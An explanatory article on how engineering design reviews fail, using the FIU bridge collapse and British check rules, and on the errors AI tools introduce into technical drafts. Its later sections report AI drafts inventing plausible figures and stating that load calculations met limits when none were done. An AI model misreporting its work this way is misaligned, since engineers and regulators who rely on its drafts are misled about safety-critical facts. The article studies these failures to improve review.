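# How reviews of engineering documents fail, and what changes when AI writes the draft

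## What engineering review is for, and how AI entered the drafting

In an engineering review, someone other than the author examines a technical document before anyone builds, operates or repairs anything based on it. The documents include drawings, calculations, safety analyses and work plans. Mistakes are easy to correct on paper but may kill people once they are built in steel or concrete. Authors are also poor at finding their own mistakes, because an engineer who misreads a drawing once tends to misread it the same way again.

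Practice differs between countries and industries, but the usual order is similar. The *originator*, traditionally a person and now sometimes a software system, produces the first version. A colleague then does a *check*, an examination meant to find errors before the document is used. On larger or riskier jobs, an *independent review* follows, by people who had no hand in the document and do not share the originator's method, employer or assumptions. An approver then signs the document, and it goes to the people who will build from it. In the United States, a licensed engineer in *responsible charge* signs most structural work, and has the legal duty to direct and control the work that he or she signs.

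### One calculation, from draft to building site

For example, to connect a steel beam to a column in an office building, a fabricator welds a plate to the column, and four bolts in a vertical row fasten the beam to the plate. The calculation must show that the bolts, the plate and the weld can carry the load at the beam's end, here 300 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of thirty tonnes.

The originator takes that load from the computer analysis of the building's frame and chooses 20 mm bolts of a common high-strength grade. Under the European design rules, each bolt can resist 94 kN of shear. Four bolts sharing 300 kN carry 75 kN each, so the originator writes that the bolts are adequate.

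The arithmetic is right, and the bolts still fail the design rules. They sit 50 mm out from the face of the column, so the load also twists the row. With bolts 70 mm apart, the inner two lie 35 mm from the middle of the row and the outer two 105 mm, and the twist pushes each outer bolt sideways with a force of

300 × 50 × 105 ÷ (2 × 35² + 2 × 105²) ≈ 64 kN.

The sideways 64 kN and the downward 75 kN act at right angles, so each outer bolt carries √(75² + 64²) ≈ 99 kN, over its limit of 94 kN. A fifth bolt would fix this.

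The checker should catch this by comparing the load with the frame analysis and the formulas with the design standard, redoing the arithmetic, and asking which calculations a connection of this type needs. An independent reviewer should start from the drawing and the load, and work out what bolts the connection needs without looking at the originator's calculations. The reviewer should also question the originator's assumptions, such as whether 300 kN is the largest load the beam will carry, including during construction.

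The approver rarely repeats any of this, but confirms that the right people examined the right things and resolved their questions. The approver may also add an *overview check*, a short look at whether the result is plausible. Four bolts at the end of such a beam look ordinary, so an overview check would probably miss the twist. Builders catch other problems, such as holes that do not line up or a bolt that no spanner can reach.

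A design can also change after it has been checked. Suppose the checker did find the error and the connection now has five bolts. Two months later the client puts heavier equipment on the floor, and the end load rises to 400 kN. The outer bolts are over their limit again, at about 98 kN, and only a fresh check of the connection will show this.

### How a review fails

An *escaped error* is one that is still in the document at approval. Errors escape in a few distinct ways, which the same connection can illustrate.

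Sometimes the scope of the review is too narrow. The client pays for a review of the finished building's design, and nobody checks the frame partway through construction, when a beam may carry loads it will never carry again. An outside firm reviewed the design of the pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami, but not the partly built stage at which the bridge collapsed in 2018.

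A reviewer with the right scope may still follow the author's reasoning instead of checking it independently. Suppose the author argues that the threaded part of each bolt lies clear of the shear plane, which would raise the resistance from 94 kN to about 121 kN. The argument is sound in general but may be false for these bolts. A reviewer who reads it before looking at the bolt lengths already has a reason to agree.

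The bolt torque shows a different weakness. The error is an omission, so there is no wrong line for the checker to notice. Someone who only checks each step on the page will approve them all and miss it. Finding an omission takes a list, written or remembered, of what the document should contain.

A design change made after a good review can invalidate it, as the heavier equipment does here. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, a late change to the rods that held up two suspended walkways doubled the load on a connection, and 114 people died when the walkways fell in 1981.

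Finally, a person may sign without examining anything. The approver sees the checker's initials and signs, while the checker, short of time, had counted on the approver to look properly. This is a *rubber-stamp review*, and it leaves the same signatures as a real one.

### How a language model drafts a technical document

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a piece of writing. On its own it has no information about a particular building, so firms connect it to their files. *Towards AI Adoption in the Structural Engineering Profession* (Sundal, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the first projects a structural firm can try, after which the files can serve as a basis for new proposals, reports and calculations. It also describes phone apps that record an engineer's photographs and spoken notes on site and write a first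 draft of the visit report. Nuclear companies have begun to draft safety documents with similar tools.

The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software cuts the firm's documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When an engineer asks for a calculation for the beam connection, the software converts the request in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model with the request. The model then writes the document a few letters or a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. Many current systems first work through the problem at length, and some run a calculation program and copy in its result.

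Errors can enter at either stage. The nearest passage may come from an earlier project with a weaker grade of bolt, or from a superseded revision of the right project. The old calculation used as a pattern may itself leave out the twist. If the files contain nothing useful, the model may supply a typical value. In all of these cases the sentence about the bolts will probably read the same, because the model words it from what it has learned about how engineering reports sound, whether or not 94 kN is the right figure for these bolts.

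In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101*, a guide from Ontario's engineering society, Longo, Shannon and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model's false statements are hard to spot without expertise in the subject, because the writing is so convincing. They also describe the models as word predictors that do not reason, which understates what current systems can do, but the warning does not depend on that description. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), based on a literature review and 21 interviews with engineering leaders, insurers, clients and licensing officials, also describes AI text as often looking authoritative whether or not it is accurate.

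A *fluent error* is a wrong statement written so well that its style gives the reader no warning. Models can flag uncertainty, and developers train them to. But the model writes those flags too, so a reviewer cannot take a missing flag as a sign that a figure is sound.

### How far engineering firms use AI

Survey figures differ widely, largely because the surveys cover different questions and different people. The series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, comes from a national survey of US adults and counts only the use of generative AI, the type that produces text or images, on the job. Fasano (2026), in *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture*, polled engineers and architects about AI tools in general. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports a poll by the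 website Omni Calculator that included students. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reports a survey by the software company Bluebeam about AI use in a firm's operations. The surveys in *AI in Commercial Property and Construction Report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) and *5 Numbers That Define Engineering's Business Outlook in 2026* (Jain, 2026) concern organisations.

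| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | US workers in architecture and engineering jobs | 27% used generative AI for work in early 2025, 63% in early 2026 |
| Fasano | At least 300 engineers and architects, 2026 | 88% use AI tools at work, 21% daily |
| Allwork.Space | Over 400 engineering professionals and students, 2026 | 86% use AI, 6% trust its results without hesitation |
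| ASCE | 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals worldwide, 2025 | 27% use AI in their operations |
| Storey and colleagues | 1,883 construction professionals worldwide, early 2026 | 39% of organisations in early pilots, 19% in regular use, about 4% in wide use |
| Jain | 628 leaders of US engineering firms, January 2026 | 47% of firms have a formal AI strategy, up 18 points in a year |

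The national series is the best of these for tracking change, since its sample does not depend on an interest in engineering or AI. It is still noisy. The survey reaches about 5,000 adults a quarter, and architects and engineers make up roughly one in fifty US workers, so each quarterly figure for them probably comes from fewer than a hundred people. The share fell from 36% to 27% in one quarter before it climbed.

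None of these surveys measured how many engineering documents began as AI drafts. The nearest evidence covers all occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that about 61% of US workers who read documents for technical information use generative AI to help with that task. The share is about the same among workers who prepare research reports.

Although AI use is widespread, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that it saved only about 3.2% of working hours in architecture and engineering jobs in spring 2026. That is a little over an hour in a forty-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. It suggests that AI still helps with passages and first drafts more than with whole design packages.

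Firms commonly get this help from AI features in software they already have, according to *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce, and Teams* from NCSEA, the US federation of structural engineers' associations. Storey and colleagues note that a firm can acquire AI this way without deciding to buy it. People may not notice that they are using it, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their figures for AI use as a lower bound. A checker may therefore receive a document without anyone knowing which paragraphs AI wrote. Jain reports that 11% of firms with 25 or fewer staff have an AI policy, compared with 82% of those with 500 or more.

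In the Omni Calculator poll, 52% of engineers said they check with quick hand calculations and 29% said they look things up in textbooks or manuals. But for the beam connection, the obvious quick calculation, 300 divided by 4, gives 75 kN and confirms the wrong answer.

### What an AI draft removes

A person's draft shows some signs of how it was made. An originator who is unsure about the twist on the bolts may pencil a question mark in the margin, leave a cell blank or write a vague sentence where the others are exact, and experienced checkers look at such places first. These signs were never reliable, because confident engineers have always produced neat, wrong calculations, and even before language models, the printed output of analysis software hid much of how a result was reached. But conventional software applies a fixed method that a checker can learn and gives the same answer to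 the same input, which the ACEC Research Institute points out is not true of generative AI.

AI software gives every paragraph the same polish, which removes the signs of doubt but not the gaps. An AI draft can omit the twist as easily as a human draft can, but without leaving the blank cell that might have led someone to notice the omission.

AI drafting also changes what a signature means. When an engineer writes the calculation, at least one person has worked through the problem before anyone signs. An engineer who requests a draft from AI and reads the result is acting as a checker, so the file can carry three signatures even though nobody has designed the connection. In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) lists connection design checks among the tasks best suited to automation. He argues that as such work moves to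 software, firms will still have their drawings and calculations, but their engineers will lose the learning that came from producing them. One respondent in Storey and colleagues' study worried that newly qualified staff were already "blindly trusting" AI.

An AI draft may well contain fewer slips than one by a tired engineer, and a good system may include the twist more often than a hurried junior engineer would. The ACEC Research Institute expects that as drafts improve, reviewers will shift from spotting obvious errors to finding subtle ones. How much the lost clues matter therefore depends on what kinds of error remain in AI drafts and whether a checker can see them.

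## Commissioning a review that is independent in fact

Whoever commissions a review determines much of what it can find by choosing the reviewer, the scope, the time allowed and the budget. All four went wrong on the footbridge at Florida International University (FIU).

The bridge was to cross an eight-lane road in Miami. Its main span was a concrete truss 174 feet (53 metres) long, in which a single row of diagonal members along the centre joined the walkway to the roof. The builders cast it beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March 2018. Five days later it fell onto the traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

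### How the FIU review shrank

FIGG Bridge Engineers designed the bridge for the building contractor, MCM. For an unusual concrete bridge like this one, the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) required an independent review by a firm with no other part in the project. That firm had to verify the design with different software and its own methods, not just read through the designer's calculations.

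In its 2015 proposal with MCM, FIGG planned for a different FIGG office to do the independent review, and the price included nothing for an outside firm. FDOT told FIGG on 30 June 2016 that this was not acceptable, so FIGG had to find an outside reviewer when the design was already under way and no money had been set aside for one.

Louis Berger, an engineering consultancy, offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks, including an analysis of the joints between the truss members. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger told FIGG that its price covered a very thorough scope, and that "a lesser fee may be associated with less effort/value". The next day FIGG wrote back that the scope was unchanged and the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger accepted and agreed to finish in seven weeks. Louis Berger and FIGG signed the contract on 16 September, a month after the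 work began and three days after Louis Berger certified the foundations.

Louis Berger then modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in its members. It did not analyse the joints, or the bridge at any stage of construction. Its engineer reported having suggested an analysis of the joints, but told investigators that "the budget and time to do this actually was not agreed upon" and that the construction stages were outside the scope. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the scope, and the design standards that applied to the review covered construction stages. In February 2017 Louis Berger nevertheless sealed a letter certifying that it had verified the plans for the truss and that they met state and federal requirements.

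Louis Berger was not qualified for the job either. Florida required reviewers of complex concrete bridges to employ at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience of such bridges, and FDOT had rejected the firm's application in 2013. A data-processing error then put the firm on FDOT's online list of approved companies. Louis Berger referred FIGG to the website, and FIGG did not ask for the approval letter that would have settled the matter. FDOT accepted the certificates without checking its own records.

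FDOT's engineers also reviewed the plans, but they neither made calculations nor read FIGG's. In June 2016 they had warned FIGG to watch the sliding forces at the joints, where the bridge later failed, through every phase of construction, but nobody outside FIGG ever calculated those forces.

### How large the error was

The joint that failed was at the north end of the span, where a diagonal, member 11, met the walkway at about 32 degrees. The builders had cast the diagonal on top of concrete that had already hardened, so only friction and some steel bars kept the two from sliding apart. The diagonal pushed along the walkway towards the end of the bridge, but it also pressed down, and this clamping force added to the friction.

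Under the US bridge design code, and with the friction factor of 1.0 that FIGG chose, the resistance of such a joint is

0.9 × (strength of the steel bars crossing the joint + permanent clamping force).

The bars supplied 288 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force, about 4.4 kN). FIGG put the clamping force at 1,233 kips, which gives a resistance of 0.9 × (288 + 1,233) ≈ 1,369 kips. It put the sliding force at 978 kips, so the joint appeared to have a large margin.

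Both figures were wrong. In calculating the clamping force, FIGG counted the weight of pedestrians, who are not always there, and scaled the loads up by the code's safety factors. Scaling up a load is cautious when the load does harm, but here the weight helped hold the joint, so scaling it up made the joint look stronger than it was. Engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) recalculated the clamping force after the collapse and got 967 kips. The error in the sliding force was much larger.

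| Joint at the foot of member 11 | FIGG's design | FHWA's check after the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding force | 978 kips | about 1,826 kips |
| Resistance | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Force as a share of resistance | 71% | 162% |

These figures include the code's safety margins, so the actual load was closer to the joint's actual strength than 162% suggests. This is probably partly why the span stood for five days. To meet the code, the joint needed nearly four times as much steel across it.

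The FHWA figure for the sliding force is the average result of four models, which four engineers built with four software packages. The results differ by about 2%. FIGG had a model of the completed bridge that gave about 1,990 kips at this joint, but it designed from other models with lower results. NTSB could not establish why FIGG used the lower results.

A full review would have calculated the sliding force and the resistance at each of the truss's eleven joint regions, at every stage of construction. When FHWA did this for the stage when the bridge fell, the force exceeded the resistance at four of them. FIGG's final calculations left out three of the eleven, including one of the four overloaded ones. A reviewer who had only listed the joints and looked for a calculation for each would have found that three were missing.

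The construction stage mattered as much as the joint. In the finished bridge, a tower and a second span would have helped hold the north end of the truss. The second span had not been built when the bridge collapsed, so Louis Berger's model of the finished bridge could not represent the structure as it stood that day. Louis Berger was a separate company using separate software, but it could not have found this error with that model.

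The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It also faulted the state's manual, which asked reviewers to confirm the design results independently but did not mention the joints. If the manual had mentioned them and a qualified firm had done the check, the collapse "might have been prevented".

Florida has since closed some of these gaps. During the FIU project, FDOT let FIGG submit its 90% complete plans for the truss without any review documents. Designers must now include the reviewer's certification at both the 90% and 100% stages, according to FDOT (2024). FDOT's *Welcome to Structures Plans Review* says the department's own specialists now review every local project that contains a structure in the higher of the state's two categories. These steps make it harder to skip a review or hire an unqualified firm, but they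 would not by themselves reveal that a certified review had left out the joints.

### The British check categories

Britain reorganised its checking of bridges after four steel box-girder bridges, whose decks are long hollow boxes of thin plate, failed during construction between 1969 and 1971. They were in Vienna, Milford Haven, Melbourne and Koblenz. The two collapses in 1970 killed four people at Milford Haven in Wales and 35 in Melbourne. The British government set up a committee of inquiry under the physicist Alec Merrison.

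National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a standard from the company that runs England's motorways, traces the present system to these failures and to Merrison's report. The ministry decided to examine a design's criteria and methods itself and to rely on a certificate of independent check for the computations. It also introduced "approval in principle", an agreement on the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis, which the designer must obtain before starting the detailed design. Because all four bridges had failed while partly built, the method of construction needed checking too. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges (2002) still listed a 1974 standard on the independent checking of erection proposals and temporary works.

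The amount of independence depends on the structure. The table follows the February 2025 edition, which National Highways has since replaced.

| Category | Typical structures | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m that follow every standard | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
| 1 | Single spans from 5 m to under 20 m that follow every standard | Another engineer, who may be on the design team |
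| 2 | Everything that fits no other category | A separate team, which may be in the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, including any with a span over 50 m, post-tensioned concrete or a novel design | A separate organisation, which the approving authority must accept |

The FIU bridge's length, its novelty and its post-tensioned concrete (squeezed by steel rods and cables to keep it from cracking) would each have put it in category 3. FIGG originally planned a check by another of its own offices, but that would have met only the requirement for category 2.

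Under National Highways' rules, the checker must build separate models and do separate analysis, without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. This is a general rule, not limited to category 3. The checker does see the drawings, the schedules of reinforcing bars and the agreed design criteria, and the two sides may consult during the work to make sure their results are comparable. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, they must tell the approving authority at once.

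Letting the checker compare results with the designer's is useful because a large difference is a quick sign of a mistake. But a checker whose answer differs may then look for the error in the check rather than in the design. Whoever commissions the review can reduce that risk by asking the checker to record a result before seeing the designer's.

The designer and the checker also both sign the approval in principle, so if it contains a wrong load or an unsuitable method, they may both work correctly from the same mistake. The checker must report anything in it that needs changing, but may not notice the mistake. The British designer also proposes the checker, as FIGG did. For category 3, the choice needs the authority's agreement, based on experience and competence, which guards against an unqualified firm but doesn't prevent a low fee.

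### What a second check is worth

The value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a set of drawings contains 100 errors, and each of two checks has a *detection rate* of 70%, meaning that it finds 70% of the errors present. If what one check misses has no connection with what the other misses, the first leaves 30 errors and the second finds 70% of those:

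0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, so 9 errors get through.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 are invisible to both checks, perhaps because both work from the same wrong load or because neither covers the joints. Each check finds 87.5% of the other 80, so its detection rate is still 70%, and nobody who looked at either check alone would see a difference. Together they let through

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 0.21, or 21 errors.

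The first check finds 70 errors in both cases. An independent second check finds 21 more, but one that shares the first check's blind spot finds only about 9 more, so the client gets less than half the value for the same fee. A third independent check would cut the remaining errors from 9 to about 3. A third check with the shared blind spot would cut them from about 21 to 20, and no number of further checks with that blind spot could reduce them below 20.

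These rates are only illustrations, and real errors differ in how hard they are to find and how much harm they do. But the calculation helps explain why so many reviewers of the FIU plans gave so little protection. The project had 37 reviewers, from the university, the state, the federal highway agency and the county, as well as the outside firm. FDOT's engineers did no calculations, and the outside firm did none for the joints.

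Two checks that each miss 30 errors in a hundred could together miss fewer than nine, or even none if they missed different errors. A client can push towards that by giving the second reviewer a different task from the first. For the beam connection with the twisted bolts, the first checker might follow the originator's calculation line by line, while the second designs the connection from the drawing and the load. The second checker might miss a slip on the originator's page, but is more likely than the first to notice that the page has no calculation for the twist.

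### How AI drafting changes the commission

An outside review that starts from the drawing and the loads takes about the same effort however the designer produced the draft. Suppose a design costs $100,000 and its review $20,000. If AI cuts the design cost to $40,000, the same review goes from a fifth of the design cost to half. A client who budgets for review as a percentage of the design fee would reduce the review budget to $8,000 without deciding to have less review. The time allowed for review can shrink in the same way when a draft that used to take two months arrives in a week.

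On present evidence, this pressure is mostly still to come, because the time savings that Bick and colleagues measured are too small to change the price of a design much. The FIU case shows what can happen when it arrives, since Louis Berger's fee fell by 45% while the written scope stayed the same.

AI could also make the review itself cheaper and faster. The analyses that Louis Berger left out repeated the same type of calculation at eleven joints and several stages. A reviewer with software that could set up and run them might have finished them within seven weeks. An engineer would still have had to decide which joints and stages to include. Experiments are needed to find out how far an AI tool can be trusted with the checking itself.

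The other difficulty is that the reviewer may use the same AI tool as the originator. If the tool leaves the twist out of the originator's bolt calculation, it may well do so again when the reviewer asks for an independent one. Both calculations then give 75 kN per bolt, and the agreement looks like confirmation. In the arithmetic above, the missing twist now belongs with the errors that neither check can detect.

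Hiring a reviewer who uses a different developer's model should reduce shared errors but probably won't eliminate them, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. Errors can also come from shared project files. If both firms connect their tools to the same folder and it contains a superseded drawing, two quite different models can repeat the same wrong load. The two firms may not know that they use the same tool if it came built into their other software.

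Florida's rule that the reviewer must use a different program from the designer was written for conventional analysis software, but the reasoning also applies to AI. National Highways makes the checker responsible for the accuracy of every computer program used in the check and its suitability for that use, and this rule applies to AI too. An engineer can meet that duty for a conventional program by testing it against problems with known answers. Because a language model's answers can vary, the reviewer would have to verify the particular results that the check relies on.

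### What the commissioning document should specify

The client should write the commission, or hire an engineer to do it, and should pay the reviewer directly. FIU had no licensed engineers on its staff and left the reviewer's appointment to the design and construction team, so the firm whose work was under review also negotiated the reviewer's fee.

- The parts and stages to examine, by name. For the FIU bridge one sentence would have been enough: "For every joint of the truss, at every stage of construction, calculate the force and the resistance independently from the drawings." The document should list exclusions too, so that the client can see them and find someone else to cover them.
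- The fee and the time for that scope, with a rule that nobody may reduce either without a written list of the work that will drop out. The client, not the designer, should sign that list.
- The people who will do the work, with proof of their qualifications directly from the body that issued them.
- What the reviewer receives, and when. The drawings, loads and site data come first. The designer's calculations, if the reviewer sees them at all, come after the reviewer has recorded results.
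- The freedom to challenge the starting assumptions, including the loads and the agreed method of analysis.
- The software on both sides. Designer and reviewer should each declare the analysis programs and AI tools they used, with versions, what they used them for, and which project files the tools could draw on. Where both relied on the same tool or the same file, the reviewer should repeat that part by another method.
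- Who decides when the designer and the reviewer disagree, and where they record the answer to each comment.
- The wording of the certificate. It should list the joints, stages and loads that the reviewer analysed, and anything in the scope that the reviewer did not do. Louis Berger could sign a general statement that the plans complied with the requirements, but would have found it harder to sign a list of eleven joints it had not analysed.

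## The errors AI puts into technical drafts

Knowing that AI wrote part of a document helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows which errors to expect. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, ran a trial in which an AI tool drafted one chapter of a reactor's safety analysis. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail the errors that nuclear safety analysts found in the draft.

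### How the Idaho chapter came about

The laboratory is converting the containment building of an old experimental reactor into a test site for small new reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The US Department of Energy must approve a safety analysis for such a facility. The trial covered the first chapter of that analysis, which describes the plant and the site and summarizes the *safety case*, the document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team assumed that the building would house a gas-cooled reactor that exists only as a generic design.

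The tool was a pre-release Microsoft product for writing permit applications. It uses retrieval-augmented generation and divides planning, searching the files, writing and reviewing among several copies of a language model. The team loaded design descriptions, calculation reports and a hazard evaluation, took the outline from an industry template and wrote a prompt for each section. Nobody running the tool specialised in nuclear safety.

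The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government cloud service that hosted the tool had approved only models of that generation. The service was due to retire GPT-4o a month after the report came out. The tool's file indexer could read text but not tables or images, and its feature for comparing sections with one another did not work.

The analysts found the chapter incomplete but usable as a first draft. They estimated that it would cut the time needed to write the analysis by about half. The analysts are experienced, but the team did not time the work with and without the AI draft to check their estimate. The estimate also excludes the independent review that follows.

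Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) had originally proposed a stricter evaluation. They planned to compare the draft section by section with the facility's approved safety analysis, have independent experts score it against a checklist, and have Department of Energy staff review it like a real submission. The case study reports none of these tests. The approved analysis follows an older template, so the team had no finished chapter to compare with the new one.

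### Errors on the surface

The chapter contained instructions left over from the prompts, first-person remarks and fragments of the conversation between the copies of the model. The software limited how long the copies could discuss a section, and sometimes cut them off and put the unfinished exchange into the document. The tool also defined the same abbreviations several times, repeated material across sections and added unnumbered subheadings.

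A reader can notice an odd passage without understanding reactors, but may not be sure what it is. One analyst asked whether such a passage was left over from a prompt or was standard for that type of document.

### True statements about the wrong design

The tool described an emergency core cooling system and the use of boric acid to control the reactor. Both are safety features of water-cooled reactors, but this reactor is gas-cooled and its safety design relies on neither. The tool also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test building can take only 20 megawatts. One analyst attributed the error to the model generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors. These passages would have looked normal in another plant's safety analysis, so an editor who knew only how such documents should read would have left them in.

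The laboratory found the same problem in separate work on operating power stations. A US plant that wants to raise its power output usually has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to amend its licence, and the application often exceeds 150 pages. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) tried to recreate the application for the Farley plant in Alabama, using the real one to check the result.

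For the section on the machinery that moves the control rods, the team gave AiVA, the laboratory's own system, which runs on GPT-4o, the matching sections from other plants and asked it to write Farley's. An expert found most of the wording acceptable. But much of the text came from the application for the Byron and Braidwood plants, and the draft gave the temperature of the water entering the reactor as 554.2°F. Farley's is 541.1°F, and the figure in the Byron and Braidwood application is 555.1°F. When the team also supplied pages from Farley's own documents, the draft gave 553.8°F. A smaller model, which the laboratory had trained further on the regulator's archive, essentially copied the section from the Catawba plant and then added pages of irrelevant text.

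Examples from earlier applications still helped more than anything else Mapes and colleagues tried. They scored each draft for similarity to the real Farley application, on a scale where 1 means identical. Giving AiVA the matching section of earlier applications as a pattern for each new section raised its score from 0.26 to 0.39, and three smaller models made similar gains. Further training on the regulator's documents slightly raised the score of the one model they tested, from 0.356 to 0.374. Retrieval from the plant's own documents made no measurable difference.

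That score reflects subject matter and wording more than facts. Real applications for five other plants or pairs of plants also scored well against Farley's, so a draft can score well and still contain another plant's numbers.

### Wrong numbers in the right format

The design document for the Idaho test building limits total leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500. The unit and the test pressure were right, and no source document contained the wrong figure. The error loosens a safety limit, so a building that leaked at 9,000 would fail the real test but pass the one in the draft.

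The licence study shows how plausible such errors can be. Mapes and colleagues asked five AI systems for the peak design pressure of six containments, the buildings that must hold in steam after an accident. Of the 30 answers, 14 were wrong, but all 14 were within 20% of the true figure. For example, two systems gave 50 for Farley, where the correct figure is 54. An overview check would probably have missed all 14 errors.

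One system, a research mode of OpenAI's o3-mini that took about eight minutes per question, got all six right. When the researchers reworded the Braidwood question to ask for the pressure in "psig", the usual unit, it answered wrongly. They conclude that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the result. One example is weak evidence for that, because a language model can also give different answers to identical wording. In either case, a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

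Wording also affected retrieval. A small model with access to about 7,000 pages of Farley documents could not answer a full question about the containment's peak design pressure because the search found an irrelevant page. The bare phrase "peak design pressure containment" brought up the right page and the right figure. In another answer, the model took MSLB (main steam-line break) to mean "Minor Stationary Leak".

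To measure how much the models knew, the team had one language model write 450 questions from the Farley application and another grade the answers from 0 to 100. AiVA averaged 59 without retrieval, and 53 and 46 with two retrieval methods. Two smaller models scored between 33 and 50, and answers that only repeated the question scored 5. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The drop in AiVA's scores with retrieval is still a useful warning to firms that expect a model to get the numbers right because it is connected to their files.

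AiVA's Farley drafts also reported work that nobody had done. One stated that updated loads from earthquakes and accidents were within the allowable limits, but no one had calculated any updated loads. The examples from other plants contained similar statements, and the model copied the wording without the calculation behind it. A checker can catch a wrong number by comparing it with its source, but can catch this error only by asking for the calculation. Louis Berger's certificate for the Florida bridge posed the same problem, because a reader could not tell from its wording that the firm had not analyzed the joints.

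### Missing items

The Idaho chapter contained few numerical values and left out some critical facts about the facility. Some values, such as the margin by which the control rods can shut the reactor down, were missing because engineers had not yet settled them. Others were in tables and diagrams that the tool could not read.

The tool's settings also affected what the draft left out or added. The passages it retrieves normally overlap, so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context. When the team removed the overlap, the draft described the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling systems and neighbouring facilities. When the team accepted only the closest matches to the prompt, the draft omitted the wind and snow loads. When the team accepted very loose matches, the tool added features that many nuclear sites have, such as a second control centre, without clear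 support in the files. The team tested most of these settings only once, so some differences may be due to chance. A reviewer would not normally see the settings.

The team then gave the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to two chatbots with newer models, ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6. The scores run from 1 (poor) to 5 (no significant deficiencies).

| What the laboratory scored | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
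|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Links to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both chatbots gave the correct leak rate. ChatGPT scored 5 for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when a reading goes out of range. Leaving it out introduced no factual error. Claude described the system's three independent channels and the rule that two must agree before a shutdown. It also cited a document and section for each technical statement, so a checker could go straight to the source.

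One section is a small sample. Suppose it contained 30 facts that someone could check, and a model gets one fact in twenty wrong. The chance that all 30 come out right is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. A full safety analysis with 2,000 such facts would then contain about 100 errors. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. It shows that newer models can draft this section much better than GPT-4o did, without giving an error rate for either of them.

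### How often a model guesses

When the files do not contain a value, the model can leave a gap, say that it does not know, or supply a likely value. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built its AA-Omniscience test to measure this behaviour. The test penalises wrong answers and lets a model say that it does not know. Many other tests deduct nothing for a wrong answer, which rewards models for attempting every question. The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

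Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Published in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September | 92% |
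| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

These rates apply only to the facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a document needs 100 facts and the model knows 70 of them. A model that guesses 59% of the time on the other 30 inserts about 18 guesses and marks 12 gaps. At 4%, it inserts about one guess and marks 29 gaps. The second draft is much easier to check, though it looks much less finished.

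The test uses general factual questions, so the rates don't transfer directly to a tool that drafts from project files, and the ranking may not either. But the gap between these leading models, published within weeks of each other, is wide enough that a reviewer needs the model's name and version to estimate how many invented values to expect, because knowing only that a document was "drafted with AI" helps little.

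With one group of settings, the Idaho tool inserted a note that certain dimensions were "to be confirmed" from a named report. Sinha Roy and colleagues counted this as a drop in quality, and it would be one in a finished safety analysis. In a draft that still has to be checked, the note is useful because it marks where a fact is missing and where to find it.

### Which errors better models remove first

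Surface errors will probably disappear first. Some of the Idaho ones came from the pre-release software rather than the model, and people report and fix the faults they can see. Newer models also seem to describe the wrong design less often, at least when they have the right documents.

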